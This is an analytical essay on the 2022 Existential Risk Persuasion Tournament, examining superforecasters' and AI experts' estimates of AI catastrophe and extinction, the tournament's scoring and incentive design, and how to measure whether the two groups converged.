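# How little forecasters changed their minds about AI risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

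## The tournament, its participants and its questions about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity this century. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances that artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes would kill a large part of humanity or all of it. They explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. About half were "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record on short-run questions. The others were experts, most of them specialists in one of the risks. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it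 at 3%.

The organizers included Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director; Josh Rosenberg, who managed the project; and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research popularized superforecasting. They published the results in a working paper of more than 700 pages, Karger (2023), *Forecasting existential risks*, and later in a journal article, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

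### Why superforecasters and experts

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that arguments about extinction often rest on a probability that nobody states. People at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but they seldom say what probability they start from. Karger wanted a published set of numbers that anyone could use as a reference point, if only to say that they were much more or much less worried. Karger compared this to inflation forecasting, where economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s.

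Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. Experts know the subject, but people who already fear a technology may be the most likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years, and few of them know much about machine learning. In the interview, Karger allowed that superforecasters' low estimates might reflect ignorance of the topic and that experts' high ones might reflect bias.

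The tournament had experts and superforecasters argue with each other, since polling them separately would have produced two numbers and no way to choose between them. If the experts have information that the superforecasters lack, the superforecasters' estimates should rise once they hear it. If the experts have talked themselves into an exaggerated fear, a few months with careful sceptics should bring their estimates down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later described finding out whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts as one of the main aims. The organizers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions is linked to beliefs about the long term.

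That second aim explains why some of the tournament's 172 questions were about the next two years and others about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a plan to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. People need to know whom to believe about AI before 2100, so the organizers also tried out two possible early signs of a good long-range forecaster: writing explanations that persuade others, and correctly predicting what other participants would say.

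### Who took part

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters together with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, each of them had either received the label in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues or finished among the top performers in a later short-run tournament held by the company. The label is therefore evidence of accuracy only on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, and no one has yet had the chance to build a track record on questions as distant as the year 2100.

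Finding experts took more work. FRI wrote to organizations concerned with existential risk, to university departments and to academic and company research labs, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. One notice, on an online forum for the effective altruism movement, invited people who had studied existential risk formally or informally and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months. Hundreds expressed interest. Two independent analysts then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, with a third person to settle disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. The 80 it selected were:

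- 32 experts on AI
- 15 "general" experts, who study long-run risks to humanity as a whole
- 12 experts on biological risk
- 12 on nuclear risk
- 9 on climate

The experts ranged in seniority from graduate students to well-published AI researchers at leading industrial and academic labs. Williams counts 14 biological-risk experts (the working paper counts 12), including eight graduate students and one professor.

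The working paper correctly reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's own write-ups reverse the two totals. One is the post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, which reports 80 superforecasters even though its results table has 88 answering the AI questions.

The groups differed in background as well as training. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a local meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in the movement consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

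The AI experts' median reflects the views of people who had thought about existential risk, heard about the tournament and were willing to spend months debating the subject. The organizers acknowledge that their experts do not represent their fields, so it would be a mistake to read 3% as the opinion of AI researchers in general. A machine-learning researcher who finds the subject silly had little reason to apply. It is hard to say how much this raised the experts' figures, because FRI kept participants' institutions and roles confidential.

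### What the questions asked

The two AI questions most relevant here each had three deadlines: the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. For the catastrophe question, participants gave the probability that AI would cause more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by the end of it. With a world population of about eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. For the extinction question, they gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000".

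The five-year window excludes slow harms, such as a decline in population over several generations. The extinction threshold is stricter still, because the answer would be no if a few thousand people survived on remote islands. Both questions also depend only on how many people die or survive, so a future in which AI systems took permanent control but left most people alive would not count under either.

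Some better-known estimates of AI risk use broader definitions than the tournament's. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a century, but he counted any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people die out. Hadshar lists several other estimates from before the tournament, including 5% by 2070 from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, who used a definition like Ord's, and 1.9% by 2100 from the forecasting site Metaculus for AI killing more than 95% of humanity. The AI experts' 3% falls within that range, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is well below it. Hadshar also notes that the tournament produced the first public forecasts of AI extinction risk from superforecasters with an incentive to be accurate.

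### The final estimates

Participants could revise their forecasts over four stages. The table shows the group medians after the last stage, and its bottom two rows repeat the 2100 figures quoted earlier.

| Question | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
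| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It suits these forecasts better than a mean because a single very high answer or a zero has little effect on it. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. Among 88 people, that answer alone would raise the arithmetic mean by about 0.25 percentage points, which is some 2,500 times the group's final median of one in a million. The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, is the usual alternative for such lopsided data. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and at least one superforecaster answered exactly zero at every stage.

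The median doesn't show how widely individuals within a group differed, and in a small sample it can shift depending on who is included. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% among all 29 respondents, but 2% among the 21 of them who also answered a survey after the tournament. The 78 superforecasters who answered that survey had a median of 0.225%. The gap between the groups is similar in both samples (roughly eightfold in the full sample, ninefold in the smaller one), but the individual figures are less precise than their decimal places imply.

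Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that all these estimates could be too high or too low. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds (one in so many) gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave a percentage. Superforecasters and experts are probably less affected by the format, since they are more used to probabilities or had settled views beforehand, but the tournament did not test this. Since both groups answered in the same format, the difference between them is easier to trust than either group's figure alone.

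### AI beside the other risks

Experts were more worried than superforecasters about almost every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. (Karger, speaking from memory in the 2024 interview, mistakenly gave the 6% and 1% extinction totals as the figures for AI alone.) The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI.

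The next table compares the median AI forecasts with those for nuclear weapons, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for pathogens, from Williams. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Difference in percentage points | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
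| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Extinction from natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 5.6 |

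Engineered pathogens are an exception to the claim that AI divided the groups most. The experts' median for extinction from them was a hundred times the superforecasters', a far larger multiple than for AI. But only seven biological-risk experts answered the final version of that question, and participants did not debate it. FRI feared that detailed discussion might show someone how to make such a pathogen, so it asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Among the dangers that participants debated, AI divided the groups most on either measure, though for extinction by 2100 the multiples for AI and nuclear weapons are nearly equal.

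Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons, and the difference is clearer at nearer deadlines. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear experts' median for extinction caused by nuclear weapons was 20 times the superforecasters'. For catastrophe by 2030, the multiples were 35 for AI and 2 for nuclear weapons. At later deadlines, the AI gap is larger in percentage points, because all the probabilities are higher, but smaller as a multiple.

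On nuclear weapons, the groups' forecasts differed by only a factor of two for catastrophe but by much more for extinction. FRI suggests that they may have disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. On AI, most of the disagreement already appeared in the catastrophe forecasts. The superforecasters' median for extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. By this rough measure, the groups had fairly similar views of how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction, and disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe was.

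The superforecasters still took AI risk seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one. FRI also asked all participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share before and after the tournament. Asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answer.

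Both groups ranked AI at or near the top of the list of risks, but after a summer and part of an autumn working on the question, their estimates of extinction risk from AI still differed by about a factor of eight. Karger and coauthors end the abstract of the 2023 working paper by asking why superforecasters were "so unmoved" by the experts' much higher estimates, and why the experts were equally unmoved by the lower ones. They find it most puzzling scientifically that rational people with an incentive to persuade each other did not converge after exchanging millions of words and thousands of forecasts over several months.

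## How the exchange was organized and what was rewarded

Superforecasters worked separately from experts in the first two of the tournament's four stages. The two groups argued with each other in the third and read what other teams had written in the fourth. Karger described this sequence in the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, and said that participants gave a probability and a written rationale for it at every stage. Karger estimated that they wrote more than five million words.

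### The four stages

An AI expert might have started in June 2022 believing that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In the first stage, the expert would have worked alone and entered a forecast before seeing anyone else's. Karger said that the organizers spent about six months on definitions, and that the one for an AI-caused catastrophe ran to about three pages, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. With a shared definition, forecasters who gave different numbers would at least be disagreeing about the same event.

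The organizers had a methodological reason for starting in private. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had set out a plan for tournaments of this kind a few months earlier. They favoured procedures modelled on the Delphi method, in which members of a panel write down their own judgments and reasons before any discussion. Private answers also give a baseline for measuring later movement. (The plan covers a larger research programme than the 2022 tournament, so it is a guide to the organizers' thinking and not a record of the rules they used.)

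In the second stage, each expert joined a team of experts from different fields, so the first people to challenge an AI expert's forecast included specialists in nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate. If the organizers spread the AI experts evenly across the teams, about six in ten of an AI expert's teammates knew more about some other danger than about AI. The superforecasters discussed the same questions among themselves.

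This arrangement let the organizers record each group's considered view before the other group could influence it. It also let each group rehearse its case among people likely to agree. Karger and Tetlock knew that this risked conformity. In their plan with Atanasov, they wrote that even teams of superforecasters struggle to apply the standard checks on it, such as appointing a devil's advocate. They gave even odds that teams mixing generalists and specialists would outperform teams of only one kind.

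The organizers merged the teams in the third stage. The AI expert could then, for the first time, read superforecasters' numbers next to their reasons, reply to them, and revise the 5%. A superforecaster on the same team could do the same, but would have found few AI specialists to question. If the team had the same make-up as the whole tournament, about two in every ten members would have been AI specialists. One superforecaster recalled being aware of only a small fraction of the other participants.

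The two groups also met late. Another participant recalled having worked on the tournament for months before the groups could talk, and said that the first team stage had required a certain amount of activity on the forum but the mixed stage had not. An expert who was tired of the subject by then could read the superforecasters' objections without answering them.

In the fourth stage, teams wrote up their discussions on wiki pages and then read other teams' pages. Hadshar describes the team rationales as summaries of the main arguments behind different members' forecasts. A team therefore did not need to agree on one number, and could report that some members were at 5% and others at 0.1%. Both groups had contributed to each summary, so readers saw their arguments side by side, but secondhand and without being able to question the people who had made them. Participants could revise their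 forecasts until October 31, 2022.

Direct argument between the groups took up one of the four stages, and the organizers left it largely unsupervised. Participants wrote to each other on an online platform, mostly in comment threads where a reply might arrive days later. Karger told Rodriguez, the interviewer, that nobody had to spend a set number of hours on video calls working through a disagreement. No moderator looked for pairs of people who were failing to converge or helped them find out why. Such guided exchange is usually called adversarial collaboration, and Karger and colleagues had listed it in their plan as the standard remedy for deep disagreements within teams.

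### Fifty-nine questions

AI extinction was one of 59 questions in the main tournament. FRI's total of 172 probably counts each deadline separately, since a question such as the one on AI extinction asked for three forecasts. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each participant also received a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions. The organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to answer more, and some answered every question.

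The recruitment notice from Tetlock's team, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, set a minimum commitment that comes to between 36 and 48 hours over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who gave only the minimum would have had well under an hour per question if they tried all 59, including reading, writing and revisions, or about two and a half to three hours per question if they kept to 15. The tournament ran longer than the notice had promised, since even a start at the very end of June would have meant more than 17 weeks.

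The long list of questions made it harder to study persuasion on AI. A superforecaster and an AI expert who disagree about extinction in 2100 might make more progress by discussing a nearer-term question, such as how much computing power the largest AI experiment will use in 2030. But that question was optional for most participants, and only two AI experts answered it, compared with 33 superforecasters. Karger called the spread of questions a flaw. The organizers couldn't tell whether the groups had converged on the shorter-run questions, because too few people gave both an early and a late forecast on them.

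The notice offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomized trial. Ten people who filled in the application survey would also win $2,000 each, with better odds for those who answered certain forecasting questions accurately.

Pay for engagement gave people a reason to stay and post, but it did not favour one forecast over another. An expert could earn it by defending a forecast of 5% until October or by dropping to 1% in July. Any financial incentive to give a particular forecast had to come from the scoring.

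### Scoring forecasts against events

The organizers scored forecasts for dates up to 2030 by comparing them with what happens. On one such question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

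The Brier score is a common way to grade such an answer. If *f* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that turned out to be correct, then

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If Bostrom has not affirmed this by the end of 2030, the forecaster who said 1% put 99% on the correct outcome and scores 0.0002, while the one who said 9% scores 0.0162. If he has affirmed it, they score 1.9602 and 1.6562, so the forecaster who said 9% does better.

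An expert who believes the probability is 9% might be tempted to report 1%, perhaps to fit in with the superforecasters. But the expert sees a 9% chance of the outcome in which 1% scores badly. Weighting the two possible scores by that belief gives an expected penalty of 0.1638 for reporting 9% and 0.1766 for reporting 1%. No answer has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

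The organizers hoped forecasters would update when persuaded, and a proper scoring rule encourages this. If a superforecaster's argument persuades the expert that the chance is 5%, reporting 5% gives the expert the best expected score. If the argument fails to persuade, the expert does best by staying at 9%. Forecasters earn less on average if they copy a forecast they don't believe or keep one they no longer believe.

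The incentive to report honestly becomes very weak when probabilities are tiny, as they were for AI extinction by 2030. Someone who believes the AI experts' median of 0.02% but reports the superforecasters' 0.0001% adds only 0.00000008 to their expected Brier score. That penalty is about 160,000 times smaller than the one for misreporting in the Bostrom example, even though the reported probability is 200 times lower than the one they believe.

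For this reason Karger and colleagues recommended the logarithmic rule for existential risks. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of *f*, so the best possible score is 0, and anyone who declares an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. Under this rule, misreporting the extinction forecast lowers the expected score about 140 times less than misreporting the Bostrom forecast. The incentive to report the extinction forecast honestly is still small, but it is far larger in relative terms than under the Brier score.

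Questions about extinction have another problem that no rule can fix. The organizers can reward or penalize forecasters only if humanity survives, and in that case whoever answered zero has the best score. A participant who cared only about money would therefore answer zero whatever they believed. With probabilities this small, the gain would be trivial, and most participants presumably cared more about getting the answer right. But accuracy scoring gave them little additional reason to try.

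Someone who thinks the world is ignoring a grave danger might also be tempted to overstate it to provoke action. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock noted that some scholars want scoring rules that penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. They rejected the idea, arguing that researchers should keep the forecasts unbiased and leave policymakers to decide how much caution a given probability calls for. A proper scoring rule protects against strategic exaggeration only if someone eventually scores the forecast, and most participants will not live to see their forecasts for 2100 scored.

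### Scoring predictions of other people's forecasts

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment about a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. The method suits a forecasting tournament because organizers can score predictions as soon as the other participants have given their forecasts.

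One objection to rewarding agreement is that people might settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three give the same answer. If they all settle on zero, none of them gains by doing the work, because anyone who moved to 500 million alone would lose the prize. The same is true if they all settle on 100 million.

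Their solution depends on what the players believe about one another. Suppose Bob and Charlie are sure that Anna will do the serious modelling regardless, and that anyone who does it will get the same result. Then 500 million is the only answer that can win, and they have to do the modelling too. In practice, the solution needs participants who have a reputation for hard work and accuracy, and who expect careful people on the other side to reach roughly the same conclusions as they do.

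That second requirement fits AI risk poorly. An expert who puts the risk at 5% and knows how superforecasters think does not expect them to arrive at 5% after careful work. Karger and colleagues warned that the method breaks down if a team replaces analysis with a stereotype of the other side, for example by mirroring the presumed obsessions of "China hawks" about biological war instead of studying the question. They planned to prevent this by relying on superforecasters, whose track records would give others reason to trust them. The tournament's organizers had not chosen its experts for such records.

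How much the mismatch distorted the forecasts depends on what the organizers scored. In one version of reciprocal scoring, participants submit a single forecast and earn more the closer it is to the median of the others' forecasts. In another, they submit their own forecast and a separate prediction of what the others will say, and only the prediction is scored. According to Hadshar, participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of experts and of superforecasters, and their reciprocal score depended on the accuracy of those predictions.

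The scoring rule determines whether someone who privately believes 5% gains by reporting 1%. Suppose this person correctly expects the median of the other participants to be 1%. The table gives the penalty under each rule. The first row is hypothetical for a question about 2100, because it assumes that someone will be there to score the answer.

| What the organizers compare | Penalty for reporting 5% | Penalty for reporting 1% |
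|---|---|---|
| Own forecast with the outcome (expected Brier score) | 0.0950 | 0.0982 |
| Own forecast with the others' median (squared distance) | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Separate prediction of 1% with the others' median (squared distance) | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule in the middle row, the expert gains by hiding their belief. Under the rule that Hadshar describes, in the bottom row, the expert gains nothing by hiding it, because they can enter 5% as their own forecast and 1% as their prediction of the superforecasters' median. But they gain nothing by being honest either, since entering 50% or zero as their own forecast would not change the reciprocal score. The incentive that FRI says it gave for accurate long-run forecasts was therefore indirect. To predict the superforecasters' median well, an expert had to pay attention to how the superforecasters reasoned, which might lead the expert to reconsider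 their own forecast, though the score didn't require them to.

One superforecaster remembered the rule differently, later recalling that the organizers had scored long-range forecasts by their closeness to the median of the other participants, excluding those the forecaster had interacted with. The superforecaster worried that this encouraged groupthink. Any confusion would be understandable, since Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had predicted that teams would see a question and its reciprocal version as the same thing. Their plan also used both designs, pairing ordinary forecasts with separate predictions in the main text and scoring people's own forecasts in the mathematical appendix.

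The appendix allows an estimate of how far someone who believed the second version might have shaded their answer. In the model there, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize for matching others with weight π. Leaving out the cost of effort, a forecast *f* is worth

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)²

where θ is the true value and *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts. Someone whose best guess of the truth is *m*, and whose best guess of the average is *g*, does best by reporting a weighted average of the two:

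*f* = (α*m* + π*g*) / (α + π)

If a forecaster's best guess of the truth (*m*) is 5% and their best guess of what others will say (*g*) is 1%, they report 3% when they care equally about truth and the prize, and 2% when the prize matters three times as much. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that each forecaster starts with no prior opinion and receives an unbiased piece of evidence about the truth. Under that assumption *g* equals *m*, so a forecaster does best by reporting their estimate honestly. Participants who arrived in June with firm and opposing views about AI did not fit this assumption.

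If many participants moved their long-run forecasts towards the overall median, the two groups' final forecasts would have been closer together than their actual views, because an expert at 5% would have lowered their forecast and a superforecaster at 0.1% would have raised theirs. This misunderstanding could help explain some apparent agreement, but it is a poor explanation for the large gap that remained. The effect would be different if people aimed for their own group's median, since each group's forecasts would then cluster more tightly around that median.

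A forecaster may also ignore private knowledge, such as a brilliant article in an obscure language, when predicting the forecasts of people who lack it. Karger and colleagues' solution is to use large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With ten people, it is 35%. But AI experts' relevant knowledge was often more a sense of the field built up over years than something others might find in an article, and that is hard to pass on in a comment thread.

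The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from short-run questions. Karger, Tetlock, Joshua Monrad and Barbara Mellers found in their working paper *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that people who try to predict each other's predictions are often as accurate as people who try to predict events directly. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, the two measures also correlate highly when both forecasts date from the same time. This is good evidence that the method can work where participants share a body of evidence and can expect others to read it in much the same way.

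Reciprocal scores are weaker evidence of accuracy about 2100. Karger and colleagues call them a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as they prove useful against harder tests, and say that nobody knows how quickly their link with accuracy fades over time. Hadshar is also unsure whether the link holds for long-range forecasts. It is therefore unclear how to interpret the tournament's finding that people who predicted others well also tended to give lower estimates of risk.

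### Prizes for persuasive rationales

Tetlock's team told applicants in the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on the persuasiveness of their rationales as well as on accuracy. According to the recruitment notice, explanations should change people's views "in the right direction". Hadshar reports that good rationales could win prizes.

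Karger and colleagues wanted to reward "educators, not demagogues", and a prize for persuasion alone would reward whoever argued most cleverly. They therefore proposed to score each rationale by how much it improved its readers' forecasts. The score would be the average reduction in the squared error of readers' forecasts after they read the rationale.

Suppose a superforecaster's rationale moves an expert's forecast from 9% to 5% on whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that general intelligence exists. If he does not, the expert's squared error falls from 0.0081 to 0.0025, and the rationale's score is 0.0056. If he does, the error rises from 0.8281 to 0.9025, and the rationale's score is −0.0744.

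The formula also discourages exaggeration, because writers expect to gain the most by bringing readers to the number they themselves believe. A writer who believes 5% expects to gain 0.0016 by moving a reader from 9% to 5%. If the writer overstates the case and the reader drops to 1%, the expected gain is zero, because 1% is as far from 5% as 9% is.

The calculation can't yet be done for AI extinction by 2100 because the outcome is unknown. Anyone awarding a prize in 2022 for a rationale on that question had to use a substitute, such as a judge's opinion of its quality or the number of readers it persuaded. Counting persuaded readers would reward an argument just as much for leading them away from the truth as toward it. A judge might do better, but would also have to assess the argument without knowing the outcome.

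However the winners were chosen, the prizes went to the people who wrote the arguments. An expert who persuaded a superforecaster to go from 0.1% to 2% might win something. The superforecaster got no prize for changing their mind, and had no ordinary accuracy score to improve on a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had hoped that the highest compliment between teams would be "your explanation moved us to change forecasts on which our credibility hinges", but participants could leave their long-range AI forecasts unchanged without losing any money. The prizes may not have motivated the writers much either. One superforecaster remembered that there were rewards for comments that influenced others, but gave them little attention.

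## How far the AI risk estimates moved from stage to stage

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that "few minds were changed" during the tournament, even among the most active participants. Karger described "minimal convergence of beliefs" in the working paper, and Karger and colleagues concluded in the journal article that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Those verdicts cover the whole tournament and include no threshold for how much movement would have counted as material. After the results came out, one superforecaster who took part wrote that the AI experts and superforecasters had converged somewhat on AI during the persuasion stages. The same participant wrote that the superforecasters had generally become more sceptical, which took them further from the experts. If both statements are right, the experts must have lowered their estimates too, and by more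 than the superforecasters did.

Neither that account nor Hadshar's summary of the AI results gives the medians for the first three stages, so they don't show how far each group's estimates moved for either extinction or catastrophe.

It also matters when the superforecasters' median fell. If it fell in the second stage, before they had met the experts, the experts' arguments had nothing to do with it, and the likelier causes are further reading and the company of fellow sceptics. If it fell in the third or fourth, the superforecasters became less worried after reading the experts' case, which would be a much worse result for anyone hoping that discussion brings people together. The same participant thought that discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months, and that other teams' wiki pages added almost nothing. That suggests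 most of the movement came early, but it is one person's impression.

A group's median can also stay the same when its members change their estimates. One expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise theirs, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but still thought the overall change was small. Suppose five superforecasters give estimates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 2% (invented numbers), and an expert persuades the last two to raise theirs to 3% and 5%. The median is still 0.4%. It changes only if the middle person changes their estimate or someone else moves from one side of the middle to the other. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If some participants drop out, the median can shift even though nobody changed their mind.

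### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. The final medians for extinction by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%, about 2.6 points apart. This measure suits someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to probability. With eight billion people alive, 2.6 points is a difference of about 210 million expected deaths.

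Ratios are a better guide than percentage points when probabilities are small. A forecaster who moves from 0.001% to 0.1% has moved less than a tenth of a percentage point, but now considers the event a hundred times as likely. The experts' final median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for catastrophe.

Ratios also depend on how the question is phrased. If the tournament had asked for the chance that AI does *not* cause extinction by 2100, the same beliefs would have produced medians of 99.62% and 97%. The ratio would then be 1.03, and the groups would seem to agree almost perfectly.

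Log-odds avoid this problem. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which comes to −5.57 for 0.38% and −3.48 for 3%. The gap is 2.1, and it would still be 2.1 if the question were about survival. For catastrophe the gap is 1.8.

By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed amount to their log-odds whatever their starting estimate. A gap of 2.1 corresponds to a factor of about eight. To move from the superforecasters' median to the experts', someone would need evidence about eight times as likely to turn up in a world where AI causes extinction by 2100 as in one where it doesn't.

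Here are all three measures for the final medians at each deadline.

| Question | Deadline | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.02 | 200 | 5.3 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 1.07 | 37 | 3.6 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.34 | 35 | 3.6 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 4.27 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 9.87 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

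When probabilities are this low, the ratio and the log-odds gap nearly always lead to the same conclusion about whether two groups have moved closer together, but the percentage-point gap often leads to a different one.

### Whether the groups converged

Suppose the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 had started at 4% and the superforecasters' at 0.6%. These starting values are invented, but the final ones, 3% and 0.38%, are real. Both groups would have become less worried. They would have converged in percentage points, with the gap shrinking from 3.4 to 2.6, but diverged in relative terms, with the ratio growing from 6.7 to 7.9 and the log-odds gap from 1.9 to 2.1.

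Which group moved more depends on the measure. The experts' median fell by more points, but the superforecasters' fell by a larger share, more than a third compared with a quarter. The experts started higher, so their median could easily fall by more points even though its proportional drop was smaller.

Whether there was some convergence, as the participant claimed, therefore depends on how convergence is measured. Since the final medians are known, we can calculate how high the experts' median must have started for the claim to hold on each measure. The superforecasters' starting medians below are again invented, and all are above their final median of 0.38% because the superforecasters reportedly became more sceptical.

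| Superforecasters' starting median (invented) | Experts' start needed for convergence in points | As a ratio | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | above 3.12% | above 3.95% | above 3.92% |
| 0.6% | above 3.22% | above 4.74% | above 4.67% |
| 0.8% | above 3.42% | above 6.32% | above 6.14% |

The gap between the two groups narrows more easily in percentage points than on the other two measures. If the superforecasters' extinction estimate fell from 0.6%, the experts needed to start only a little over 3.2% for the gap to narrow in points, but close to 5% for it to narrow on the other measures. For catastrophe, if the superforecasters had started at 3%, the experts would have needed to start above about 13% for the gap to narrow in points and above about 16% for it to narrow in log-odds.

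Log-odds are the fairest scale for judging persuasion, because a given piece of evidence counts equally for both groups. The participant's account doesn't show whether the groups converged at all on that scale, but it suggests that any convergence came from the experts, since the superforecasters were moving away from them. This is consistent with "minimal convergence", but not with both groups moving slightly towards each other.

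### What splitting the difference would have looked like

It's hard to call a change small without some idea of how much change would have been reasonable. One benchmark is the midpoint between the two groups' estimates. If two people have thought equally hard about a question, and neither has reason to think they are the better judge, they might meet in the middle.

The midpoint between the two groups' final medians for extinction, in log-odds, is (−5.57 − 3.48) / 2 = −4.52, or about 1.1%. To meet at that midpoint, the superforecasters would have had to nearly triple their estimate, and the experts would have had to cut theirs by almost two thirds. For catastrophe, the same calculation gives a midpoint of about 5.2%.

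Averaging the percentages directly would give 1.7% for extinction, but this would be an uneven compromise because the superforecasters would have to more than quadruple their estimate, while the experts would have to cut theirs by less than half.

Neither group had to accept the other as an equal, of course. One superforecaster's impression was of knowing as much about AI risk as any of the experts they had dealt with, and someone who believes that has little reason to defer. An AI expert might equally doubt that a good record on elections and oil prices says much about machine learning. A more modest benchmark lets each group give the other's view some weight *w* of less than one half:

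new log-odds = own log-odds + *w* × (other group's log-odds − own log-odds)

If each group had given the other's judgment a weight of 20% and its own 80%, the superforecasters would have gone from 0.38% to 0.58% and the experts from 3% to 2%. The experts' figure would then have been about 3.5 times the superforecasters', less than half the actual ratio of 7.9.

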